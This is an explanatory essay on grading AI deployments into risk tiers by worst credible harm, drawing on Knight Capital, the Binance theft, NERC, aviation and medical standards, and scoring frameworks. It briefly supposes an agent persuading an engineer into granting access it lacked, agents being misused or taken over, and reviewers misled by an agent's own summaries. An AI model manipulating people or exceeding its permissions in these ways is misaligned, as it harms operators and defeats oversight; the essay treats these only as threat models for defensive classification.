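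The safest approach is to treat an approver as another node in the graph. The classifier continues tracing past that person unless they can check the action independently and the action fails without their consent. This applies even when a company's reviewers are conscientious, because their care mainly reduces the chance of harm, and they may be tired or misled when a harmful action reaches them.

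### Knight Capital's order router

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router didn't use AI, but its history shows that a system's job description can reveal little about its reach. The router failed on 1 August 2012, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

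In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. On that server the setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

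While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. Knight lost more than $460 million. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, and the price moved by more than 10%.

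Knight had several controls that might have limited the damage:

| Control | Why it didn't stop the router |
|---|---|
| $2 million limit on the account where the trades collected | Exceeding it didn't trigger an automatic stop |
| Monitoring screen | Staff had to notice the problem themselves, and the screen didn't display the limits |
| Cap on order prices | It didn't apply to these 212 orders |
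| 97 automatic emails about an error before the market opened | Staff generally didn't read such messages |

The $2 million limit is the most instructive. The unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw the account growing soon after the market opened, but the router kept trading while they looked for the cause. To fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made it worse by activating Power Peg there too. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it evidently knew how to enforce a limit.

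According to the SEC, Knight's earlier review of its controls had mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, instead of considering how the router might malfunction. Someone classifying the router could have found the danger by asking what would stop it if it sent too many orders, even though they couldn't have predicted that a technician would miss a server. Someone at Knight would have had to notice the problem and disconnect the router.

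### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the exchange's own report on the theft.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and sent a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.

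Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, then moved on to others. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026; headline figure in Singapore dollars) reported that money was still leaving nearly four hours after the first theft, while Binance tried to lock down its systems. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.

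On a graph, the path runs from the AI tool to the developers' systems, then to the signing service and the wallets. An inventory that described the tool only as "internal" would not show this path. But commentators disagree about how much the tool mattered.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI. The other steps relied on familiar tactics and weaknesses, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission for deploying software. "None of it required a model," Segal said. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) gave AI a larger role, at least in its headline, which attributed the hack to employees getting AI to write software without checking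 the result closely.

That headline has some basis. Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* reported that the first engineer was searching for a popular AI coding tool when they downloaded the tampered software. But someone searching for any other program could have made the same mistake, and the search for an AI tool doesn't explain the later steps. Binance described the attack as "not a single isolated breach". Segal's account fits the sequence better, although his company sells a product for detecting suspicious activity in video calls and so benefits from attention to fake interviews.

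If the attackers could have reached the two developers without the AI tool, removing it wouldn't have prevented the theft. The tool would still belong on the trace, because a path to the wallets ran through it. The broad deployment permission may deserve more attention, since narrowing it could have blocked other paths too. The press accounts don't make clear whether the tool had extensive permissions of its own or mainly helped the attackers exploit access they already had. The case is therefore weaker evidence than Knight's that a system with a modest label can have a large reach.

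### What remains untraceable

Some connections don't appear in any document. Few people at Knight in 2012 would have thought to list a function that the company had stopped using nine years earlier. A company can search its servers for forgotten credentials and compare the agent's network traffic with its declared dependencies, but traffic shows only the connections that the agent has already used. A better solution is to block every undeclared connection. Something will probably stop working, which will reveal a dependency that nobody had written down.

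Persuasion is harder to limit, because an agent may talk to an engineer who can do many things that it can't. If the agent reports an urgent fault and asks for temporary access to another plant, a helpful engineer might grant it. The agent would then have a permission that was missing from the original trace.

A reasonable compromise on persuasion is to include anything that one person could do alone after trusting the agent's output, and to exclude actions for which a system requires two people to consent separately. Assuming that an agent can persuade anyone to do anything would put almost every chatbot in the top tier, but ignoring persuasion would leave out a plausible route to serious harm. The compromise doesn't work well for the retailer's chatbot, which talks to so many customers that no one could list what each of them might do.

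Harmless actions can also combine in ways nobody foresaw. An agent with 20 tools can use five different ones in 1,860,480 orders (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), before counting what it might do with each tool. No company could test them all. But a daily cap in the payment system would apply to every sequence that uses that system, including those nobody foresaw. No equivalent cap limits what the retailer's chatbot could reveal by combining details from several conversations, unless the retailer restricts what the chatbot can remember.

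## Grading the worst credible harm

Tracing shows which systems and people a deployment could affect, but its tier also depends on how badly it could affect them. The coding agent's path runs from the release server to every home and hospital on the grid, and harms along it could include a ten-hour blackout or the fall of a government. The classifier has to decide how far along the path the harm could credibly go and how severe it would be there.

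### From a path to a severity grade

Severity depends on who is harmed, how many, how badly, and how fast, and on whether the harm can be undone.

The classifier should look for the people the harm would affect most. A ten-hour blackout is a nuisance for most households, but it can kill someone who relies on a ventilator at home. The classifier should also count everyone who would be affected before someone would realistically notice the problem and stop the system. If the engineering firm receives 300 applications a year and nobody checks the CV tool for bias in five years, the tool could treat up to 1,500 applicants unfairly. This count also includes small harms that a system repeats every day.

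Speed matters because people have time to limit a slow harm. Knight Capital's losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so a daily review of its logs would have come far too late. If a loan model's decisions get slightly worse each month, the bank has much more time to react.

Reversibility is part of severity because it determines how long the harm lasts. If an agent deletes a database, the company may need only an afternoon to restore it from a backup. But the person classifying the system shouldn't rely on a backup that the same agent can delete. Harm that people suffer while they wait for a correction also counts, such as when a bank's payment agent freezes customers' accounts and they can't buy medicine. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, also uses reversibility to grade severity. It puts irreversible significant environmental damage in its top category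 and reversible significant environmental damage in the one below.

### A four-level scale

Words like "severe" mean different things to different people. *AI Harmonics* cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, often give the same incident different severity ratings, partly because they have incomplete information. Numerical anchors leave less room for disagreement. A company could use a scale like this one:

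| Level | Deaths and injuries | Money lost by anyone | Essential services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | No injury needing hospital treatment | Under $100,000 | Under 100 person-days |
| 2. Serious | Injuries needing hospital treatment | $100,000 to $10 million | 100 to 10,000 person-days |
| 3. Severe | 1 to 50 deaths | $10 million to $1 billion | 10,000 to 1 million person-days |
| 4. Catastrophic | More than 50 deaths | Over $1 billion | Over 1 million person-days |

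A person-day is one person without electricity, water, emergency care or a similar service for one day. The top level for deaths and money roughly follows California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The columns are roughly consistent with each other. A single death is level 3 in the deaths column, and US agencies often value preventing one death at around $13 million, which is just inside level 3 in the money column.

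If the 4,000 megawatts supply 3 million people, a ten-hour blackout means 30 million person-hours without power, or 1.25 million person-days, which is level 4. The $400 million in losses to customers is only level 3. A ten-hour outage on a cold evening could credibly cause some deaths, but more than 50 would be hard to defend. The Texas health department attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021, about two thirds of them from exposure to cold, but many homes there were without power for days.

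Measuring outages in person-days gives the same score to a million people without power for one day and 100,000 people without it for ten. The longer outage is usually worse, because pipes freeze and medicines spoil. A company could correct for this by moving any outage longer than three days up a level.

Most harms to rights have no natural unit, so they need a parallel scale in words:

| Level | Harm to rights | Example |
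|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Brief unfairness that the operator can fully put right | A firm rejects an applicant by mistake and corrects it the next day |
| 2. Serious | People lose an opportunity or control of private information, and a remedy is only partial | Applicants with foreign surnames miss interviews at one firm |
| 3. Severe | People lose their home, livelihood or liberty for a time, or intimate details about thousands of people become public | A benefits agency wrongly accuses thousands of families of fraud |
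| 4. Catastrophic | Many people permanently lose basic freedoms | A government finds and imprisons members of a minority |

The benefits example is real. *AI Harmonics* describes a Dutch system that wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefits fraud, causing financial losses and unequal treatment. Some would put that case in level 4, because the authorities also took children from some of these families into care.

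The retailer's chatbot can reach level 3. This would happen if 20,000 customers had told it about an illness or a debt and a flaw let an outsider retrieve what it had stored about all of them. The financial cost alone would be only level 2, at $3 million, based on $150 per customer for notification and compensation. The CV tool reaches level 2 for rights, and probably for money as well, since one successful discrimination claim could exceed $100,000.

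### Why the two scales can't be added

Ranking systems by the sum of their grades for rights and money is unsound. The sum depends on how much worse one level is than the next, but the level numbers give only the order of the levels.

Suppose system X has level 3 for money and level 1 for rights, while system Y has level 2 for both. With the levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, each system scores 4. Someone else could number the same levels 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, because each band of financial loss is much larger than the one before:

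X = 100 + 1 = 101, and Y = 10 + 10 = 20

X now looks five times as bad. But someone who thinks that the largest step is from minor to serious could number the levels 1, 4, 5 and 6:

X = 5 + 1 = 6, and Y = 4 + 4 = 8

All three numberings keep the levels in the same order, yet one produces a tie, one puts X ahead and one puts Y ahead. *AI Harmonics* relies on rankings for the related reason that exact severity scores are often arbitrary.

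Better numbers wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Adding different harms into one total implies an exchange rate at which some amount of money outweighs a wrongful imprisonment. Courts set such rates when they award compensation, but a company classifying its own software has no authority to set them for the people it might harm. It is better to show both grades side by side.

### Impact ratings on the North American grid

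Power companies in North America already grade their computer systems by potential harm. NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, requires this in a standard called CIP-002. Its stated purpose is to match security requirements to the "adverse impact that loss, compromise, or misuse" of a system could have on the grid. Companies rate each system as low, medium or high impact, and the rating determines which of NERC's other security requirements apply to it.

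The version in force is 5.1a, which dates from 2016. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved its replacement in March in *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026). The new version takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards. Companies may adopt the revised standards early. Both versions use the two tests below.

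A company first asks whether a device could harm the grid within 15 minutes. NERC's definition, published in the US government's official journal (Federal Register, 2013), covers devices that would do so if they were unavailable, degraded or misused. In ReliabilityFirst's *CIP low impact from the ground up*, a controller for a power plant's boiler feed pump meets the definition because the effect comes within seconds, while a device for unloading coal from a train doesn't because the plant can keep running for a while without it.

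Companies can't exclude a device just because they have a spare. If a control room has ten operator consoles, losing one might make no difference, but ReliabilityFirst says each one still counts. This makes sense for a worst-case test because an attacker who can disable one console can often disable the others in the same way.

The second test is size. NERC's *CIP-002-8* gives a shared system at a power plant at least a medium rating if it could disrupt 1,500 megawatts or more of the plant's generation within 15 minutes. It gives a high rating to certain control centres, including those that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts of generation.

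The coding agent might not meet the 1,500-megawatt threshold. If its 4,000 megawatts come from eight 500-megawatt plants, no single location reaches the threshold, although one bad release could stop all eight. NERC has separate criteria for control centres that run several plants, but a server that distributes software may not count as a control centre. The 15-minute test also fits poorly, because a faulty update might have no effect until the first cold night. Both tests suit equipment that operates the grid directly, and the time limit would be useless for slow harms such as biased hiring.

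NERC's method of choosing a threshold is more widely useful. For control centres that operate transmission lines, the new version adds up points for each line, with more points for higher voltages, and sets the boundary between low and medium at 6,000 points. FERC says NERC tested this figure in a field study of 22 organisations, some above the threshold and some below it. Under a range of conditions, none of them had an effect on the grid that would have justified a medium rating. A company could test its own severity boundaries similarly, by simulating failures of systems just above and just below them.

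### When nobody knows how often software fails

Aircraft engineers also start from consequences. In FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US aviation regulator sorts failures into five classes by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The class determines the software's level under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a company that sells software testing tools, lists how many objectives developers must meet at each level:

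| Failure condition | Typical effect | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | 69 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | E | 0 |

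According to the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), developers should satisfy every objective for their software's level. Levels A and B differ more than their total numbers of objectives indicate, because 33 objectives require independence at level A, compared with 21 at level B.

The FAA allows a catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft only if its average probability is around one in a billion per flight hour or less. Testing can't show that a program fails so rarely, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. DO-178C therefore doesn't assign a failure rate to software at any level. Instead, the level determines how carefully people must develop and check the software.

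The US military has the same difficulty. LDRA, another supplier of testing tools, quotes the military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which states that software is generally specific to its application and its reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". A worn pump fails at a fairly predictable rate, but a software fault produces the same error every time a particular input triggers it, so the failure rate depends on the inputs.

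The military standard replaces the software's failure rate with its degree of control over the hazard. A presentation from NDIA, an association of US defence companies, describes the order of the work. Engineers identify a hazard, decide how much control the software has over it, and combine that with the severity to get a "software criticality index". The index determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. There are five control categories:

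- **Autonomous:** the software can cause the accident before anyone or anything can intervene.
- **Semi-autonomous:** an independent safeguard or an operator has time to intervene.
- **Redundant fault-tolerant:** several independent safeguards would also have to fail.
- **Influential:** the software only gives an operator information for a decision.
- **No safety impact:** the software has no control over the hazard.

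For a catastrophic hazard, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both have an index of 1, which requires the most work. Redundant software has an index of 2, and influential software has an index of 3. Anyone classifying systems by worst-case harm should be careful about requiring less work because a human makes the decision. This is reasonable when an operator has other instruments to check, but not when an engineer sees only the coding agent's own summaries.

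Medical device makers sort software into three classes under the international standard IEC 62304. Software is in class C if its failure could contribute to death or serious injury, in class B if the worst result is a less serious injury, and in class A if it can't lead to an unacceptable risk. Since its first edition in 2006, the standard has required manufacturers to assume that the probability of software failure is 1. They may count only safeguards outside the software. For example, a separate mechanical limit on each dose could put an insulin pump's dosing software in a lower class, but another check in the same program could not. This closely matches the principle that only limits enforced outside a model reduce an agent's reach.

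A developer can run a million test conversations with an AI model and count the failures. This arguably makes ordinary errors easier to measure in AI models than in other software, if the tests resemble real use. But the count is a poor guide to the harm an attacker could cause, because an attacker will look for the one input in a million that works and then use it repeatedly.

These standards also differ in whether they count deliberate harm. The FAA leaves sabotage out of the external events that engineers must consider, and the Department of Defense defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. CIP-002, by contrast, covers compromise and misuse. A classifier of AI systems can borrow severity categories from aviation or defence, but has to add misuse and takeover to the failures that can cause harm.

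### Credible and merely conceivable harms

The path to a credible harm has to be in writing, with evidence for every step. That evidence might be a permission, a simulation, a similar incident elsewhere, or an expert's written reasoning. "Nobody can rule it out" isn't evidence. For the coding agent, the path to a blackout could look like this:

1. The agent introduces a fault into the code that decides when a turbine should shut down. Reviewers have caught similar faults in its drafts.
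2. The tests miss the fault because they don't simulate extreme cold.
3. The release server sends the update to every plant, as the agent's permissions allow.
4. On the first freezing evening, the plants shut down together. Engineers have reproduced this on a simulator.
5. Grid operators can't replace the lost power in time. In continental Europe, for example, they hold their fastest reserves against a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, less than the 4,000 that would disappear.

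If someone adds that the blackout spreads across the continent and brings down a government, but nobody can defend those steps, the classifier grades the harm at step 5. The rule doesn't require the harm to have happened before, because each step can have its own evidence.

Replacing the AI system with something ordinary is a quick way to find paths to harm that don't depend on what the system can do. Take the claim that the retailer's chatbot could start a war by insulting a customer who happens to be a general. No one can defend the step from the insult to the war. The path would also work just as well with a rude shop assistant, so we learn nothing about the chatbot from it.

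The FAA applies a similar standard. Engineers must assume that any single component could fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and must ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. They can disregard a single failure only if the conditions that would make it catastrophic are extremely remote, or if the failure is too physically implausible ever to happen. Multiple failures count as one unless someone can show that they are independent. By that standard, two agents that run on the same model and check each other's work could fail as a single component.

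Worst-case grading can't avoid probability altogether, because this cut-off partly depends on it. A path to harm that needs six unrelated safeguards to fail on the same day may have a sound mechanism at every step, and the only reason to exclude it is that the coincidence is so unlikely. But the cut-off needs only a rough judgement about which paths to exclude, which is much easier to make than an estimate of how often each remaining harm will occur.

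Nuclear regulators make this kind of judgement when they choose *design-basis accidents*, the accidents a plant must be able to withstand. One standard example is a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. No commercial reactor has had one, but engineers understand the physics well enough to calculate what would follow.

Property insurers' *maximum foreseeable loss* is a better model for a worst-case tier than their *probable maximum loss*. For a factory fire, the probable maximum loss often assumes that most of the protections work. The maximum foreseeable loss assumes that the sprinklers fail and the fire burns until it reaches a fire wall or runs out of fuel. A chatbot's safety training is like a sprinkler, which usually works, and a payment cap enforced by the bank is more like a fire wall. For storms and earthquakes, insurers often use "probable maximum loss"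 differently, for a loss with a stated chance of occurring, such as once in 250 years, which requires an estimate of likelihood that worst-case grading tries to avoid.

### The objection that everything becomes top-tier

An assessor with enough imagination can think of a way for almost any AI system to cause a catastrophe. A scheduling assistant could make a surgeon miss an operation, and a translation tool could garble a message between two armies. An assessor who fears blame for missing something will keep adding steps to the scenario until the result is terrible. If every system ends up in the top tier, the tier no longer helps anyone decide which systems to scrutinize most.

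Overclassifying AI systems can be expensive and can make the dangerous ones less safe. Suppose a company has 200 AI systems, ten of which could do severe harm, and an outside review costs $50,000 per system. Reviewing the ten costs $500,000, while reviewing all 200 costs $10 million. If the company has a fixed number of reviewers and they review all 200, they will spend only 5% of their time on the ten that could do severe harm.

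In his 2010 essay *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued more broadly that worst-case thinking accounts for the possible harm of a decision but leaves out the benefits and the probability. It can also support either side of an argument, because refusing to act has a worst case too. If the electricity company switches off its coding agent, a security flaw might stay open for another month and let an attacker cause the same blackout, a risk that a rule based only on the agent's worst case would leave out.

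The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds a psychological reason, which he calls "probability neglect". When an outcome is frightening, people give little weight to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. Someone who has just read a vivid account of a blackout may give just as little weight to how many things have to go wrong to cause one.

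### What the reply can and can't answer

The sociologist Lee Clarke defends worst-case thinking, which he calls "possibilistic", as a complement to thinking about probabilities in *Worst Cases* (2006). Organisations often use a low probability as a reason not to prepare, even when they have little basis for the number. Asking what would happen if the unlikely event occurred can reveal that no one has a plan for it.

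Safety engineers answer more practically that grading by consequence hasn't put everything in the top category. Aviation has used software levels for decades, and a program whose failure would only inconvenience passengers is still in level E. The grades remain distinct because engineers have to connect each failure to a defined effect. Schneier's point about benefits is a good reason not to ban a system because of its worst case, but assigning a tier doesn't settle whether to deploy it.

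The cut-off also resolves most of the objection about imagination, as long as someone other than the author challenges each written path. Otherwise the document may become a formality. Clarke's earlier book *Mission Improbable* (1999) describes this problem in "fantasy documents", such as plans for cleaning up huge oil spills that reassured the public but had little chance of working.

Engineers can still misjudge which harms a system can cause. In 1998 a fire brought down Swissair Flight 111, killing all 229 people on board. Canadian investigators concluded that the fire had most likely begun with an electrical arc in the wiring, and they found a damaged cable from the passengers' entertainment system in the area where it started. A grade based only on the entertainment system's function would have missed the fire risk from its wiring.

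The reply is weakest for harms that have neither a precedent nor a reliable model. The broken cooling pipe has no precedent, but its physics is well understood. No comparable theory predicts what a capable agent will do with a forgotten password, or how thousands of agents will behave when they react to one another. In 2026, an AI company's internal work led to a breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Someone classifying systems in 2024 would have struggled to justify including this path, and a strict cut-off might have excluded it.

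The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant made a similar mistake despite having better evidence. The plant's defences were designed for a tsunami of no more than about 5.7 metres. In 2008 the company calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but managers didn't raise the defences because they considered the underlying assumptions unproven. The wave that struck in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

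Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes to which nobody can assign meaningful probabilities. A classifier could apply that idea by shifting the burden of proof. For most harms, whoever proposes a path to the harm should have to defend every step. If the harm would be both catastrophic and irreversible, and only one step lacks evidence, the system's owner should have to show why that step would fail. The system would have the higher grade until the owner does so.

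This would have kept the tsunami on the list without adding the chatbot that starts a war, because the war depends on several undefended steps. It wouldn't help with a harm that nobody has thought of. It also gives people a reason to argue about where one step ends and the next begins, since a critic can merge three weak steps into one. An independent reviewer would have to decide whether the steps describe the path fairly.

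## Setting the tier: maximum, average or expected harm

A graded deployment has several ratings but needs one tier. The coding agent's blackout, for example, is level 4 for lost services and level 3 for deaths and money. A company could use the highest rating, combine the ratings into a score, or multiply the harm by its probability. The same system can be in the bottom tier or the top tier depending on which method the company chooses.

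### The highest rating

US federal agencies have long gone by the highest rating for their ordinary computer systems. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, covers three kinds of security failure. A system loses *confidentiality* if someone sees information they shouldn't, *integrity* if someone changes or destroys information without authority, and *availability* if people can't use the system. The agency rates the potential impact of each:

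| Impact | Effect on the agency | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Low (limited) | Performs its main functions, but noticeably less well | Minor harm |
| Moderate (serious) | Performs its main functions, but much less well | Significant harm, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High (severe or catastrophic) | Can't perform at least one main function | Deaths or life-threatening injuries |

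Most systems hold several types of information. For each kind of failure, the system's rating is the highest rating of any type it holds, called the high-water mark. NIST's glossary shows that a companion standard, FIPS 200, extends the rule across the three kinds of failure, so one high rating makes the whole system high-impact.

FIPS 199 gives the example of a power plant's control system that distributes electricity to a military base. The system's sensor data rates high for integrity and availability, while its office paperwork rates low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The whole system therefore rates high for integrity and availability, regardless of how much paperwork it holds. The plant's managers then raise the system's confidentiality rating from low to moderate, because a leak could reveal how the system works.

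NIST based its ratings on potential harm and left out likelihood. Ed Roback, who ran the agency's computer security division, said this was more prudent because every federal system faces some threat and the threat changes daily (Nextgov, *NIST releases draft security standard*, 2003).

FIPS 199 has two weaknesses as a model for AI. Its levels depend on words like "serious" and "major", without numerical thresholds. According to Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* policy, definitions developed for bodies like the Army and the CIA also don't scale well to a university, so the university wrote its own.

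The other weakness is that FIPS 199 rates the information a system holds. NIST assumed "in the interest of simplification" that this would also cover the worst the system's own processes could do. That is reasonable for a database. But the coding agent holds only code, fault reports and manuals, and the danger comes from its permission to release software. The definitions also leave out harm from authorised use. If the CV tool ranks applicants unfairly, nobody has changed any information without authority, so there is no loss of integrity as FIPS 199 defines it.

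### One high score among twelve

The ARC framework applies a similar rule to AI agents. Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, as does full autonomy. An agent whose highest score is 2 goes in the middle tier, and only an agent that scores 1 on every dimension goes in the lowest.

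The reason for not averaging is easy to see with eleven scores of 1 and one of 3:

(11 × 1 + 3) ÷ 12 = 1.17

Eleven scores of 1 and one of 3 have the same average as ten scores of 1 and two of 2, so the average doesn't show whether an agent has one severe problem or two moderate ones. A rule that put every agent averaging below 1.5 in the lowest tier would hide the 3. In one of the paper's examples, a decision support system averages 1.42 but is in the top tier because it handles regulated data.

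ARC also calculates an average, which Liu and colleagues describe as a way to separate the low and medium tiers. Under the published rule, the average never changes the result, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, and that score already keeps the agent out of the lowest tier.

The drawback of the rule is that one harmless feature can put a system in the top tier. Long-term memory scores 3, so a company's read-only assistant that remembers only employees' preferred language would be in the same tier as an agent that runs a factory, and the recommended controls would include third-party validation. Even memory within a single session scores 2, so a chatbot that can recall the previous question can't be in the lowest tier.

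Liu and colleagues score seven typical kinds of agent. Four are in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. Code autocompletion tools are in the middle tier, although elsewhere in the paper Liu and colleagues expect them to be in the lowest.

When the maximum score sets the tier, adding dimensions puts more systems in the top tier. If each dimension had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, a scheme with three dimensions would put 27% of systems there, and one with twelve would put 72%.

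Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the rule is too restrictive. Their example is ambient voice technology in Britain's National Health Service, which has high-risk features but has made clinical work more efficient. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards.

This reply is convincing for dimensions that describe harm, such as reversibility, but much less so for memory, which is a feature that may or may not lead to harm. FIPS 199 takes the maximum of several harms, while ARC takes the maximum of both harms and features. The maximum is a good rule for harms, but applying it to features fills the top tier with systems that couldn't do much damage.

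Using the maximum also means that one wrong score can change the tier. ARC's rubric gives 3 for "full transaction execution authority", yet the paper's typical transaction agent, which executes payments, scores 1 for action authority and falls in the middle tier. Correcting that score to 3 would move the agent to the top tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that different users may get different results.

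### A weighted score

Narayanan and Nagaraj use a formula for bank agents that combines three numbers:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

- *I* is impact, from 1 to 10. It measures the most financial or operational harm that a wrong or manipulated output could do.
- *A* is autonomy, from 1 if a human approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions.
- *T* is the total for the agent's tools, up to a limit of 20. A tool that reads internal data adds 0.5, one that reads external data adds 1, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5.

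The highest possible score is 38. An agent that scores at least 28.5 (75% of the maximum) is in the top tier, and one that scores at least 15.2 (40%) but less than 28.5 is in the middle tier.

The limit on *T* stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the 17 invented agents in the paper indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. Adding its tool total directly to *I* × *A* would give 32, close to the scores of agents that execute trades. The formula gives it 9.2, in the lowest tier.

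Tools can still change the tier of an agent near a boundary. An agent with *I* = 10 and *A* = 4 scores 24 without any tools, which is in the middle tier. Adding 25 tools that only read internal data would raise the score to 29 and put it in the top tier.

Multiplying impact by autonomy causes a more serious problem. Take an agent with the highest possible impact and the highest possible tool total, but with human approval of every action:

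R = 0.6 × (10 × 1) + 0.4 × 20 = 14

It is in the lowest tier, alongside an agent that feeds a status dashboard. With full autonomy and no tools at all, an agent with the same impact is in the top tier:

R = 0.6 × (10 × 5) + 0.4 × 0 = 30

The coding agent shows how far oversight alone can move a system. Its tools edit code and run tests (2.5 each) and release updates (5), so *T* is 10. With an impact of 10, its score depends only on autonomy:

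| Oversight | A | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 1 | 10 | Lowest |
| A chance to intervene | 2 | 16 | Middle |
| Daily review of logs | 3 | 22 | Middle |
| Review of exceptions | 4 | 28 | Middle |
| No review of individual actions | 5 | 34 | Top |

The possible blackout is the same in every row, because an engineer who approves every release can still approve the wrong one. The formula also leaves out how carefully the engineer checks each release.

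Narayanan and Nagaraj could reply that an agent with *A* = 1 would rarely have *I* = 10. They assign an impact of 10 to an agent with direct write access to a trading or credit system without human confirmation, and 5 to an agent that gives recommendations to a human who then decides. But then the formula counts oversight twice. An agent with *I* = 5 and *A* = 1 can't score more than 11, whatever the human might approve by mistake.

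### The case for expected harm

Caputo and colleagues want tiers to reflect likelihood as well as severity wherever both can be estimated. In their example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first or a 5% chance of the second might not be. They point out that nuclear power and aviation already use such estimates.

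Numerical risk estimates would also let a company compare safeguards. If it knew how much each safeguard reduced the risk and what it cost, it could choose the cheapest combination that brought the system down to an acceptable tier. A worst-case tier doesn't allow this comparison for safeguards that only make harm rarer, because they leave the worst case unchanged.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work out the arithmetic for a single agent. Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They start from the formula banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the probability of default times the share of the money lost times the amount owed. The equivalent for an agent is:

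expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The probability of at least one harmful action grows with the number of steps the agent takes. If each step has a 0.4% chance of a harmful action, the probability over 12 steps is 4.7% (1 − 0.996¹²). Severity is the harm that remains after subtracting what the company can detect and repair in time. Blast radius is how much the action can affect, for example how many accounts.

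It is tempting to estimate the average of each factor separately and multiply the three averages. Nagaraj and Lee show that this gives too low a figure, because an attack makes all three worse at once. They simulated 500,000 customer sessions, 3% of them under attack, with values like these:

| | Normal session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action per step | 0.4% | 18% |
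| Chance over 12 steps | 4.7% | 91% |
| Share of harm the company can recover | 85% | 25% |
| Blast radius | 1 | 2.5 |

Multiplying the averages of the three factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775, about 2.1 times as much. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The parameters are illustrative, so that ratio doesn't apply to any real agent, but the same error will occur wherever one cause drives all three factors.

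Even a correct average is a poor guide to the worst sessions. In the simulation, one session in a thousand lost more than $373,000, or 210 times the expected loss. Banks hold capital against such extremes because capital equal to the average loss wouldn't cover them. Nagaraj and Lee recommend sorting agents into tiers by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius. Probability affects the tier only through autonomy, since an agent that takes more steps between human checks has more chances to do harm.

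### When the probabilities mean something

An estimate of expected harm is useful if the harm happens often enough to measure and next year will resemble last year. Suppose the retailer checks 10,000 of its chatbot's conversations and finds a wrong delivery date in 200 of them. The error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7% to 2.3%. If the chatbot has two million conversations a year and each error costs $2 of staff time, the expected cost is $80,000 a year. The true figure is probably between $69,000 and $91,000, a range narrow enough that the retailer would make the same decision at either end.

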